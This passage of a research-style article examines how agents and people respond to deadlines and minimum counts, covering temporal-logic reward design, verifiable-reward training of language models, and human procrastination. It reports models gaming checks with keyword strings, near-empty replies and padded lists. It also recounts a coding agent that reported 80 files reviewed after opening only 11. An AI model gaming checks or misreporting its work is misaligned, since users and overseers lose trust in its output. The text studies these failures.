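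In simulations with ten training runs of 1,000 episodes each, Lin and colleagues found that the satisfaction rate settled near the required level at each level they tried. This follows largely from the switching rule, though the rate can end up higher if the reward policy happens to complete the task. The baseline robot, from Aksaray and colleagues, stayed above the required level and earned less reward.

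This robot meets the required rate with little to spare, but it doesn't wait for the deadline. In episodes where it uses the task policy, it finishes the delivery as directly as it can, then collects reward for the remaining time. Aksaray and colleagues' robot can collect reward both before and after the task. So two agents with the same reward, formula and required probability can use their spare time at opposite ends of the episode.

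A designer may set the required probability at 0.7 to allow for jammed doors and failed moves. The switching robot instead uses that allowance to ignore the task in more than a quarter of episodes. A courier that tries every time and fails 30% of the time has the same satisfaction probability as one that could always succeed but skips 30% of its jobs, though the two may be quite different to the person waiting for the parcel.

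Making the task compulsory in every episode takes away that permission. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, do this with a controller that corrects the learning agent's moves whenever a deadline is at risk. It computes the time left minus the longest time the trip could take. Suppose a robot is 12 metres from a charger on a moving vehicle. The robot can count on covering 1 metre per second, the vehicle can move away at up to 0.2 metres per second, and τ seconds remain. The margin is then

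τ − (12 + 0.2τ)/1 = 0.8τ − 12.

With 30 seconds left, the margin is 12 seconds, and the robot can pursue its reward. If it is still 12 metres away with 15 seconds left, the margin is zero and it has to head for the vehicle. If the vehicle then stands still, the robot arrives 3 seconds early.

Several schedules may satisfy the formula for a recurring task, such as visiting the charger within every window of a set number of seconds. The robot must meet the specification in every episode, but Yüksel and colleagues designed its planner to favour schedules with the fewest visits, because extra visits would leave less time to explore.

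## What trained models and people do with counts and deadlines

If work lowers an agent's reward, and the agent gains nothing from finishing early or doing more than the minimum, it should often wait for the deadline and stop at the minimum. Trained models sometimes behave quite differently. Suppose a courier has to make at least three deliveries by step 10. Research on language models with similar requirements reports four outcomes, and each needs different evidence.

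| Outcome | What the courier does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| bunching | makes its third delivery at step 10 and stops | counts and times from many runs, with and without the limit |
| overshooting | makes seven deliveries | a count of the deliveries |
| empty content | delivers three empty boxes | the contents of the boxes |
| false report | makes two deliveries and reports three | a log that the courier doesn't write |

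Bunching at the minimum is the hardest to establish, because a run can end there for other reasons. If many couriers stop after three deliveries, the minimum may be the reason, but there may have been only three parcels.

### Rewards for passing a program's checks

Developers train language models on instructions that a program can check, such as a request to use a certain word at least three times. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and each response gets a reward for the requirements it meets. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program can count words, names or list items, but it can't check whether the response answers the question.

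Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, introduced IFBench, a benchmark of 300 prompts. It covers 58 kinds of checkable requirement that don't appear in an older benchmark, IFEval. Several are minimum counts, such as at least N different personal names, pronouns or unique words. They then used RLVR to train models on other requirements, including those from IFEval. These are the results for Tülu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters:

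| Benchmark | Before RLVR | Reward for checks only | Checks plus a preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

When the model was rewarded only for passing checks, it got much better at meeting requirements and worse at general requests. Pyatkin and colleagues call this over-optimisation. In one example, the prompt was a maths problem about the price of flowers, with requirements for at least 972 words, at least 5 uses of the word "interview", at least 6 highlighted sections and a few set keywords. The model responded by repeating a string of highlighted keywords. Most of the requirements were minimum counts, which repetition helps to meet.

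The last column comes from a run that added a reward model, a program trained to predict which responses people prefer. A response that passed any check gained 1 if the reward model scored it above 7 and lost 0.5 if not. The score on general requests nearly recovered, but most of the gain on IFBench disappeared.

### Five numbers and no answer

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured constraint satisfaction and response quality separately. Constraint satisfaction is the percentage of prompts for which the response passes the program's checks. Response quality is a language model's rating, from 1 to 10, of how well the response answers the underlying request.

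Leading models that satisfied constraints more often tended to give lower-quality responses. For instance, when DeepSeek V4 Pro received a request by itself, it gave a full explanation, which three judge models rated 9.33 on average. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, its whole reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The reply passed the check, but the judges rated it 2.00.

Yoon and colleagues then trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on about 95,000 prompts, each with one to five checkable requirements. They compared ordinary RLVR with their own method, CALIF. The table gives averages over five setups, some of which let the model reason before answering.

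| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| RLVR | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Part of the drop in quality under RLVR could come from meeting the requirements themselves. A recipe that never uses a word twice, for example, will probably be bad. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model passed the checks both before and after training, so the model could have met those requirements with better answers.

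RLVR also shortened responses. The smallest model's average fell from 485 tokens (words or parts of words) to 152. The reward had no penalty for length, so a likelier cause than saving effort is that shorter responses break some requirements less often. One trained model, asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, replied only "config".

CALIF adds a test of whether the response is plausible as an answer to the request. It works as follows.

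1. Before training, the original model writes one response to the request with its requirements and one to the request alone.
2. The original model then computes how likely each response is, per token, given the request alone. For the response written with the requirements, call this score ℓ₀, and for the other one ℓ₁. Usually ℓ₀ is lower.
3. During training, a response that passes a check gets the ordinary reward. It gets an extra 0.1 if its own score lies between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁.
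4. If its score is above ℓ₁, it gets nothing.

A string of keywords is an unlikely answer to a maths problem, so it scores below ℓ₀ and misses the bonus. The upper limit guards against repetitive text, which is very predictable. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded likelihood, the smallest model's responses grew to an average of 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

An empty response still earns the full reward for its checks under CALIF, so it scores only 0.1 less than a good one. This small difference is probably enough because the training algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt. If all of them pass the checks, the bonus determines which ones the model learns from.

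CALIF achieved less than half of RLVR's gain in constraint satisfaction, though some of the difference came from RLVR responses like "config". On three other benchmarks, which also score the content of responses, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons and RLVR in 14.

### Checks on intent

*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model, called IntentCheck, to judge whether a response does what the user wanted. A response earns a reward only if it passes this check and all the others, so an empty response earns nothing.

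One test measures how often models cheat by giving them trap instructions that invite a known shortcut. For example, one trap asks for a blog title inside double angle brackets, and a model that cheats returns the word "title" inside the brackets. Other shortcuts include listing dummy entries and using strings such as "p p p" to reach a required word count. The traps are not used in training, so the model can't learn to avoid them.

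IntentCheck cut the share of traps in which the model took the shortcut from 14.53% to 7.60%. When program checks were the only source of reward, the share rose as high as 65.74%. These figures don't measure how often the model cheats in everyday use, because the prompts were designed to provoke cheating and covered only the shortcuts that Guo and colleagues had thought of.

A common safeguard in this kind of training is a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Guo and colleagues found that it didn't prevent cheating. Yoon and colleagues found that with a penalty strong enough to restore quality in their smallest model, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00.

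Training on counts doesn't always make general responses worse. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used programs to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model to judge requirements such as style. One model trained this way improved from 68.4 to 84.5 on IFEval and from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval 2. A second model improved on IFEval but fell from 16.6 to 15.5 on AlpacaEval 2.

### Lists padded to a minimum

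A minimum count can also exceed the number of items that exist. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, gave language models 558 real documents, each with a known number of items, such as the requests in an email, and told the models to list every item. In some runs, the prompt also contained a schema (a formal description of the output) that set a minimum of k entries. For an email with one request and a minimum of three, Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, a sentence that contained no request, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

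The next table covers eight open-weight models on documents with fewer than k true items, where k is the minimum (3 or 5). In the last column, software prevented the models from ending the list early.

| Length of the list | No minimum | Minimum shown | Minimum enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| fewer than k entries | 70.0% | 37.1% | 0.6% |
| exactly k entries | 5.6% | 35.5% | 71.8% |
| more than k entries | 17.4% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
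| unreadable | 6.9% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

The lists cluster at the minimum, and the comparison on the same documents shows that the minimum caused the clustering. When the schema showed a minimum, the share of lists with more entries than true items rose from 34.5% to 55.4%. The theory predicts bunching because an agent that saves effort would leave out true items once it had k of them, but these models did extra work to reach k.

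Barali and Paudel also tested whether a minimum shortens lists when documents contain at least k true items. Lists were only 0.15 entries shorter on average with a minimum, and the share of true items missing from them hardly changed. At k = 5 the lists were 0.71 entries shorter, but the uncertainty range was almost zero to 1.57. The wording "up to k" had a much stronger effect. When a document contained more than k items, models given that wording missed 49.4% of the items from the sixth onwards, compared with 14.0% for models given a minimum.

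So these models didn't treat the minimum as permission to stop, but the prompt also told them to list everything, which gave them a reason to go on. A minimum by itself might have had a different effect.

Barali and Paudel count padding as a failure, though they partly accept the objection that a model that pads a list is just obeying a schema that asked for k entries. They reason that a short list is correct data, whereas a padded one is wrong but passes every format check. About half of the extra entries also passed a check that their text occurs in the document.

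When software returned Qwen3.5-9B's short lists with an error message, the share of those lists with too many entries rose from 10.0% to 69.0%. Extra reasoning didn't help this model. In nearly nine out of ten of its padded outputs, its reasoning included a statement that there weren't enough items. Adding to the prompt that fewer items were fine removed the padding effect on average, but the models then missed 24.3% of the true items instead of 17.0%.

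### Word counts and natural length

Studies of response length show why it matters to compare results with and without a limit. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), seven models had to write critiques of 50 to 150 words. Under two versions of the prompt, 80.1% and 63.3% of critiques complied, and all the others were too long. Without a word limit, the same models wrote roughly 240 to 400 words, so the 50-word minimum didn't require them to write more than they otherwise would have.

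*Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) reports the same for minimum word counts in general. A minimum near a model's natural length barely changes its output, and only a very high one has a clear effect. For example, if a model naturally writes 310 words, its responses will cluster just above a 300-word minimum even though the minimum has no effect on them.

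Models also keep writing past points where they could have stopped. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) examined 253 descriptions that ran over a limit of 40 words. In 92.1% of them, a sentence had ended between 30 and 40 words, within the requested range, and the model kept writing. This may be because the prompts also required certain vocabulary and a certain number of sentences.

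Upper limits can make responses longer. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), every model wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much with a cap of 1,000 words as with no cap. Average lengths under that cap ranged from 280 words for Grok 4 to 881 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The cap presumably served as a hint about the expected length. However, *LIFEBench* (2025) found that models often fall far short of the requested length when asked for long texts.

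### How much of a time limit agents use

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed figures on time. Its 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, have time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The researchers also ran six models with shorter limits, down to 1/128 of the full time.

| Model | Share of the limit used |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | nearly all |
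| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82–88% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60–75% |

These shares held across the whole range of limits. Opus's share comes to about 5 or 6 hours of an 8-hour limit, and 2 to 3 minutes when the same task's limit is 1/128 as long. The finishing time therefore depends on the limit. This doesn't show that the agents put work off, because the tasks have no pass mark, so more work can always raise the score, and every model scored higher with more time.

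Cole and colleagues also changed only the time limit they stated to Opus. On the aircraft task, Opus scored 14.3 points higher when told it had eight hours instead of four, even though 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. Under the four-hour limit, it often stopped after about an hour. No run reached its limit, so the stated number must have changed how Opus planned its work. GLM-5.3, by contrast, worked for the same time on this task whether the stated limit was eight hours or sixteen.

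Other agents stop early even when their work is unfinished. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research runs that each spent less than half of the budget for model calls. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected its paper again.

Training can also directly teach models to finish close to the deadline. *AgentTime* (2026) mentions Timely Machine, a project that rewards models for using their whole time budget. A model trained this way would finish at the limit even if the work took no effort and nobody else could help.

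None of these studies rules out other possible causes of bunching. Doing so would require a task with a fixed pass mark and a randomly varied time limit several times longer than the work needs, and a record of when the agent starts and finishes. The labour-game agents learned to finish at the last step, but their time limit left them little spare time.

### Eighty files reported, eleven opened

In the Fortune article *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) describes a user who gave Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code 80 files and asked it to go through each one, flag the problems and fix what it could. The agent reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but the user then found that it had opened only 11.

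The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan about the case, so the story is a secondhand anecdote. It shows that a false report of this size can happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar jobs the agent completed properly.

According to Nolan, OpenAI said in 2025 that its coding agent Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have finished extremely difficult or impossible tasks, including a change to code that didn't exist.

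Detecting a false report requires a different check from detecting empty content. If the specification counts a file as done whenever the agent's report lists it, the agent met the requirement of "at least 80 files", but a log of opened files would have shown only 11. A designer who relies on such a log alone may still get an agent that opens and closes 80 files without reading them carefully.

Nolan's interviewees suggest two causes. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, says human graders favoured long responses, which are expensive, so developers trained models to be concise and sometimes went too far. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio says developers also train models to solve problems without too much computation. Either training would act like the cost of work in the theory. It could explain why an agent stops after 11 files, but not why it reports 80.

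### Drug reviewers and patent examiners

Bunching is easier to find in people, because public agencies keep dated records of thousands of decisions. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has agreed to target dates for its decisions on new drugs. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that these deadlines caused approvals to bunch in the weeks just before them.

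They then compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds of a problem were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved near the deadline.

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| manufacturer discontinues a dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

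The intervals are wide because few drugs have such problems. FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the same journal and reported finding no significant link in the agency's own records. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other co-authors, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found the cluster of approvals and more safety problems among the drugs in it.

The cluster is therefore better established than the harm. Even if the link with safety is real, haste may not be the cause. Difficult applications take longer, so they are more likely to reach the deadline, and the drugs in them may be riskier to begin with.

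US patent examiners have to complete a quota of work by set dates. Frakes and Wasserman (2016), in *Procrastination in the Workplace*, found that examiners finished nearly half of their first substantive reports immediately before those dates. This could be sensible planning, so they looked for evidence of weak self-control. The patent office had introduced working from home at different times for different examiners. Less supervision should make a self-control problem worse, and the share of last-minute reports did jump as soon as examiners began to work from home.

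The last-minute reports needed more revision in later rounds, which suggests that examiners working at home rushed them rather than finishing them earlier and submitting them in batches. Frakes and Wasserman attribute nearly a sixth of the annual growth in the office's backlog to procrastination.

### Which causes could carry over to AI agents

The incentive carries over most directly from people to AI agents. Under a quota that gives no credit for early work, an examiner gets the same credit for a report finished on any day before the deadline. Similarly, an AI agent rewarded only for meeting a deadline gets the same reward no matter how early it finishes.

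A full workload could also lead agents, like people, to finish work close to its deadline. A reviewer with twenty open applications will sensibly start with the one due soonest, and will finish many of them close to their deadlines even without wasting any time. An agent with a queue of tasks and limited computing time would do the same. Hard cases would also still be open at the deadline more often than easy ones, whoever does the work.

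Supervision probably matters for both examiners and agents, though perhaps for different reasons. Examiners working at home may find it harder to resist procrastinating. For an agent, the effect of supervision depends on what the check covers, as the 80 files showed.

Present bias, which kept Alice from washing the car, is less likely to carry over, because an agent with a fixed discount factor doesn't have it. But language models learn from human writing, so they could imitate human habits around deadlines without the feelings behind them. None of these experiments tests whether they do.

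Unlike people, models don't get tired or bored after eight hours of work, but their late work can still be worse. On the aircraft task, Cole and colleagues found that some agents kept working past their best design and submitted a poorer one. Saving the best version and submitting that one would help such an agent.

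## Rewarding early completion and extra items

A designer who wants work finished before the deadline, or more items than the minimum, needs an objective that distinguishes between traces that all meet the limit. For deadlines, the objective can reward leftover time or reduce a delivery's value as time passes. For counts, it can reward extra items.

### How far a trace can shift in time

Temporal robustness measures how far events can shift in time before a satisfied specification is violated. If the deadline is step 10 and the courier delivers at step 7, the delivery could come up to 3 steps later and still be on time, so its delay margin is 3. The earliness margin is the same measure for shifts in the other direction. Under F[5,10] d, which requires a delivery between steps 5 and 10, a delivery at step 7 could come at most 2 steps earlier.

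Researchers call these two margins left and right temporal robustness but disagree about which one is left and which is right. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) uses "right" for tolerance to delay, whereas *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses "left".

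Planners usually build the margin up from single statements such as "the parcel is at its destination". The delay margin of such a statement at step t is the number of consecutive steps just before t at which it was true. If the parcel arrives at step 7 and stays, the margin at step 10 is 3. The margin of an "eventually" statement is the largest margin at any step in its interval, and that of an "and" statement is the smaller of its two parts' margins. If a delivery statement is true only at the moment of delivery, this calculation gives 0, so a designer who uses it should describe a delivery as a lasting state.

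### Planning for the largest margin

Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications*, turn this calculation into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let z_t be 1 if the statement is true at step t and 0 otherwise. For the delay margin, a counter can track how long it has been true without a break:

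c_t = (c_{t−1} + 1) · z_t.

For the parcel that arrives at step 7, the counter reaches 4 at step 10, so the margin is 3, one less than the counter. A solver then searches for the movements that give the largest margin.

The experiments in that paper maximise the earliness margin. In one experiment, a drone had to stay above a height of 20 from step 20 to step 30, and below 10 from step 60 to step 70. The best plan had a margin of 23 steps. The drone stayed in each zone 23 steps longer than required, so it could start as much as 23 steps early and still succeed.

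The 2023 paper compares the two directions. A simulated agent had to visit zone A between steps 10 and 14 and zone B between steps 19 and 23.

| What the planner maximised | Earliness margin | Delay margin | Margin in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| earliness margin | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| delay margin | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| margin in both directions | 6 | 4 | 4 |

When the planner maximised the earliness margin, the agent stayed in A until step 20, because each extra step there raised the margin. It then reached B at step 23, the last permitted step. When the planner maximised the delay margin, the agent reached both zones as soon as it could. A designer who wants early completion therefore has to choose the delay margin, because maximising the other kind of temporal robustness can delay completion.

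The margin in both directions also covers cases where one event runs early and another late. In a second experiment, two drones had to keep a region under watch from step 11 to step 30. The plan kept one drone there from step 8 to step 19 and the other from step 14 to step 31. If the first left 3 steps early and the second arrived 3 steps late, the second would arrive just as the first left. This margin requires both drones to cover the region at the same time for six steps.

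Two robots that have to meet may still do so if both are 5 steps late, but may not if only one is. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022) treats shared and individual delays separately and shows that the margin for shared delays is never smaller than the margin for individual ones.

### The worst part sets the margin of the whole task

Suppose the courier has three parcels due by step 10 and delivers them at steps 4, 7 and 9. Their delay margins are 6, 3 and 1, so the margin of the whole task is 1. If the courier delivers the first parcel at step 0 instead, the margin is still 1. Only delivering the last parcel earlier raises it. An agent that maximises this margin has no reason to hurry with the other two, even if their recipients are waiting.

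The same thing happened in a surveillance task in Rodionova and colleagues' 2021 paper, where two agents had to take turns visiting a goal region and recharging. The goal visits limited the best earliness margin to 14 steps. The charging visits had larger margins, but these didn't affect the overall result.

Buyukkocak and Aksaray show that averaging temporal robustness over the steps of an interval can mislead. Suppose the courier must stay at a desk from step 1 to step 10, but leaves after step 8 and never returns. They give each step that violates the requirement a negative score whose size is the time until the violation ends. Here it never ends, so the score depends on the length of the mission. The average is 0.7 if the mission ends at step 20 and −15.3 if it ends at step 100, although the courier did the same thing at the desk. Averaging one margin per parcel avoids this problem, but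 it lets a very early parcel make up for a late one.

Another option is to require a fixed timing margin and minimise effort. Yu, Yin and Lindemann (2023) did this in *Efficient STL Control Synthesis under Asynchronous Temporal Robustness Constraints* for two robots that had to stay close together for a few steps and then go to separate regions. As the required margin rose from 0 to 3 steps either way, the robots arrived at the meeting place earlier and stayed longer. Planning time for the more complex version of the task rose from 0.3 to 47 seconds.

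Planning can also be faster with a fixed margin than with the largest possible margin. In the surveillance task, finding a plan with the largest margin took about 50 seconds, while finding one with a margin of exactly 5 took about 2 seconds. For a single delivery, though, requiring a delay margin of at least 3 under a deadline of 10 is the same as setting the deadline at 7, so the agent has no reason to deliver before step 7.

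### Learning with a required margin

These planners need a model of how the agent moves. Wang and colleagues avoided this requirement by using Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action in each state. They chose a required delay margin δ and aimed to maximise the probability of achieving it. The agent's state included its recent positions, so that the reward could depend on whether the agent would still have satisfied the task despite a delay of up to δ steps.

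They trained simulated warehouse robots for 10,000 episodes and then scored 1,000 runs of each policy.

| Task | δ | Runs that satisfied the task | Runs with a margin of at least δ | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach a storage area in time and stay for 2 steps | 2 | 96.7% | 96.3% | 8.78 |
| keep visiting two stations, each within every 3 steps | 1 | 64.8% | 55.0% | −3.76 |

The patrol task is harder because a single late visit fails it. Wang and colleagues didn't delay the robots in these runs or train a comparison robot without the margin. The results show that a robot can learn to finish with time to spare, but not how much the new objective contributed.

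The robot in the storage task stayed until the end of the episode, although two steps were enough. The reward probably explains this. Each step at which the robot has completed the stay with the required margin earns e^β, with β = 50, and every other step earns 1. If there are N such steps among the T + 1 steps of a run, the total is

(T + 1) + (e^β − 1)N.

Apart from a very slight discount, the robot therefore maximises the expected value of N, whatever β is. It is in effect rewarded for each extra step in the storage area, so a policy that achieves eight such steps in half its runs and none in the others beats one that achieves a single step in every run. The best policy therefore needn't be the one most likely to succeed, even when β is large, contrary to what Wang and colleagues argue.

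### Values that shrink with time

Discounted temporal logic lets the value of a delivery fall gradually over time. In *Discounting in LTL*, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014) argue that a fixed bound divides the future too sharply, because "near" and "far" differ by degree. In their logic, if d means that a delivery occurs, the formula F_η d has the value η(n), where n is the step of the first delivery and η is a decreasing function that approaches 0, such as 0.9ⁿ or 1/(n + 1). The value is 0 if no delivery comes.

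A designer can turn this value back into a deadline by setting a threshold. With η(n) = 0.9ⁿ, a value of at least 0.34 requires a delivery by step 10. For this kind of discounting, checking whether a system meets a threshold is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary LTL model checking.

"And" takes the smaller of its two values here too, so with two parcels, only the later one affects the result. An averaging operator would give credit for both, but Almagor and colleagues prove that adding such an operator makes some questions about the logic undecidable.

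Discounting also makes more requirements learnable. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* gives a "probably approximately correct" learning algorithm for a version of LTL in which every temporal operator has a discount. The algorithm also works for "always", because events far in the future hardly affect the value. However, if a formula uses several discount factors, the best policy may need infinite memory.

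Discounting can also create a reason to wait even when waiting earns no income, unlike in the earlier courier example. Suppose the designer wants the courier to stay on its charger always and also to leave eventually, which it can't fully do. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying for k steps scores the smaller of 0.99ᵏ and 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is highest at k = 69. With a factor of 0.9, the best stay is 7 steps. By choosing the discount factor, the designer also chooses how long the courier waits, perhaps without noticing.

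### An "eventually" that expires at random

Geometric LTL (GLTL) uses random deadlines. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017), Littman, Topcu and colleagues give each temporal operator a fixed probability of expiring at every step. If "eventually" expires with probability 0.1 per step, a courier that delivers at step n succeeds with probability 0.9ⁿ, because the operator must not expire in any of the n steps. Littman and colleagues note that policies therefore tend to favour finishing quickly.

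Random expiry needs no countdown. A deadline of 1,000 steps requires about 1,000 automaton states, but an expiry probability of 0.001 per step requires only three, for "still open", success and failure. Several obligations can also expire independently, so the score doesn't depend only on the worst part. If the expiry probability is 0.1 per step and the courier delivers two parcels at steps 1 and 9, both obligations succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.35. Delivering either parcel a step earlier raises this to 0.39.

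*Policy Synthesis* calls the meaning of nested operators in geometric LTL unclear, but *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) defines it formally, with a separate stream of random expiry events for each operator.

For a single delivery, the objectives compare as follows.

| Objective | Delivery at step 1 | Step 9 | Step 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| deadline of 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
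| delay margin under a deadline of 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 or less |
| discounted "eventually", factor 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| geometric "eventually", expiry probability 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

Under the fixed deadline, moving delivery from step 11 to step 9 raises the reward from zero to its full value, and moving it from step 9 to step 1 adds nothing. With discounting or random expiry, the first change adds 0.07 and the second adds 0.51. Those schemes suit a recipient who gets steadily more impatient, but not a blood sample that spoils after step 10.

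Discounting also encourages gambling. Suppose the safe route always takes 9 steps, while a shortcut takes 1 step if a door is open and 11 if it is closed. The shortcut has the higher discounted value as long as the door is open at least 13% of the time, so a courier that takes the shortcut could miss the deadline in 87% of its runs.

A designer can limit such gambles by keeping the deadline and adding a small bonus for finishing early. Suppose meeting the deadline earns 20 and each step left before it earns another 0.1, for a bonus of at most 1. The courier then takes the shortcut only if the door is open more than about 96% of the time. More generally, the bonus can never make it worthwhile to reduce the probability of meeting the deadline to less than 20/21 of its original value, a relative drop of about 5%.

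### Paying for extra items

Suppose a workshop needs three bolts for a repair worth 12. A fourth bolt is worth 2 as a spare, a fifth is worth 1, and any more are worth nothing. The courier has time to deliver 20 bolts, at a cost of 1.5 each.

| Reward | Bolts delivered | Value to the workshop minus delivery costs |
|---|---|---|
| 12 for at least three | 3 | 7.5 |
| 4 per bolt | 20 | −15 |
| 12 for three, then 2 for one extra | 4 | 8 |
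| 12 for three, then 2 each for up to five extras | 8 | 3 |

The payment per bolt gives the courier 12 for three bolts, as the flat reward does, but the courier keeps earning after the workshop has stopped benefiting. It also pays 8 for two bolts, which aren't enough for the repair. The capped reward works best here if the cap is right, but the designer also has to choose the cap, and the courier will stop there instead of at the minimum. Paying 2 for the fourth bolt and 1 for the fifth would need no cap, because the courier would stop when the payment for the next bolt fell below its cost.

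The problem gets worse if the counter also accepts worthless items, such as blank pieces of metal that cost the courier only 0.1 each. No price per item will then attract bolts and deter blanks, since any price that makes a bolt worth delivering makes a blank even more profitable. With a flat reward for three items, the designer loses at most three bolts to this trick, and a cap also limits the loss, but an uncapped payment gives the courier a reason to deliver 20 blanks. The designer therefore needs a reliable check on content before paying per item, much as CALIF tests whether a language model's response is a plausible answer.

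Temporal logic can create the same incentive. *Policy Synthesis* notes that when both "always" and "eventually" are discounted in G F d ("always eventually deliver"), traces with more deliveries at shorter intervals have higher values. A courier could raise its score by making deliveries nobody requested. G(r → F_η d) avoids this by rewarding only prompt deliveries in response to requests.

### When the minimum is exactly right

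Sometimes the deadline or minimum count describes what the specifier wants. A hot lunch ordered for half past twelve will be cold by then if it arrives at noon. Three chairs may be all that fit in a room, and a reader who asked for three examples has to spend time on a fourth. In such cases, an agent that stops at the minimum or uses all the time allowed is doing its job well.

Even when finishing early doesn't harm the recipient, the agent may have to drive faster, use more energy or neglect other work to do it. Slack is also useful. The robots that collected data before or after their deliveries could do so only because they got no extra reward for hurrying or delivering more.

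A plain limit is also easier to check. Anyone with a log can see whether a parcel arrived by step 10, but judging whether a courier balanced speed and battery charge well requires agreement on what each is worth. If everyone agrees that step 7 would be better than step 10, the designer can often change the deadline.

### Would the specifier pay for one more?

A practical test for whether to reward early completion or extra items is to ask what the specifier would give up to get a delivery one step earlier, or to get one more item, and whether that is worth at least as much as what the agent would use to provide it. The specifier might give up money, battery charge or another delivery. If the question doesn't mention a trade-off, most people would say that sooner and more are better.

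| Task | One step earlier? | One item more? | Suitable objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| newsletter due by Friday | no | no | the deadline alone |
| blood sample that spoils after an hour | yes, if a doctor is waiting | no | the deadline, with a small bonus for earliness |
| hot lunch for four at half past twelve | no, it would do harm | no, it would go to waste | an earliest and a latest time, and exactly four meals |
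| search for at least five software bugs | perhaps | yes, if the bug is real and new | a minimum, then payment for each confirmed bug |

The designer should ask again at several points how much the specifier values another item, because a specifier who wants a sixth bug may not want a sixtieth. A constant reward per extra item is enough if that value stays the same. Otherwise, the reward should change with the value and stop when the specifier wants no more items.
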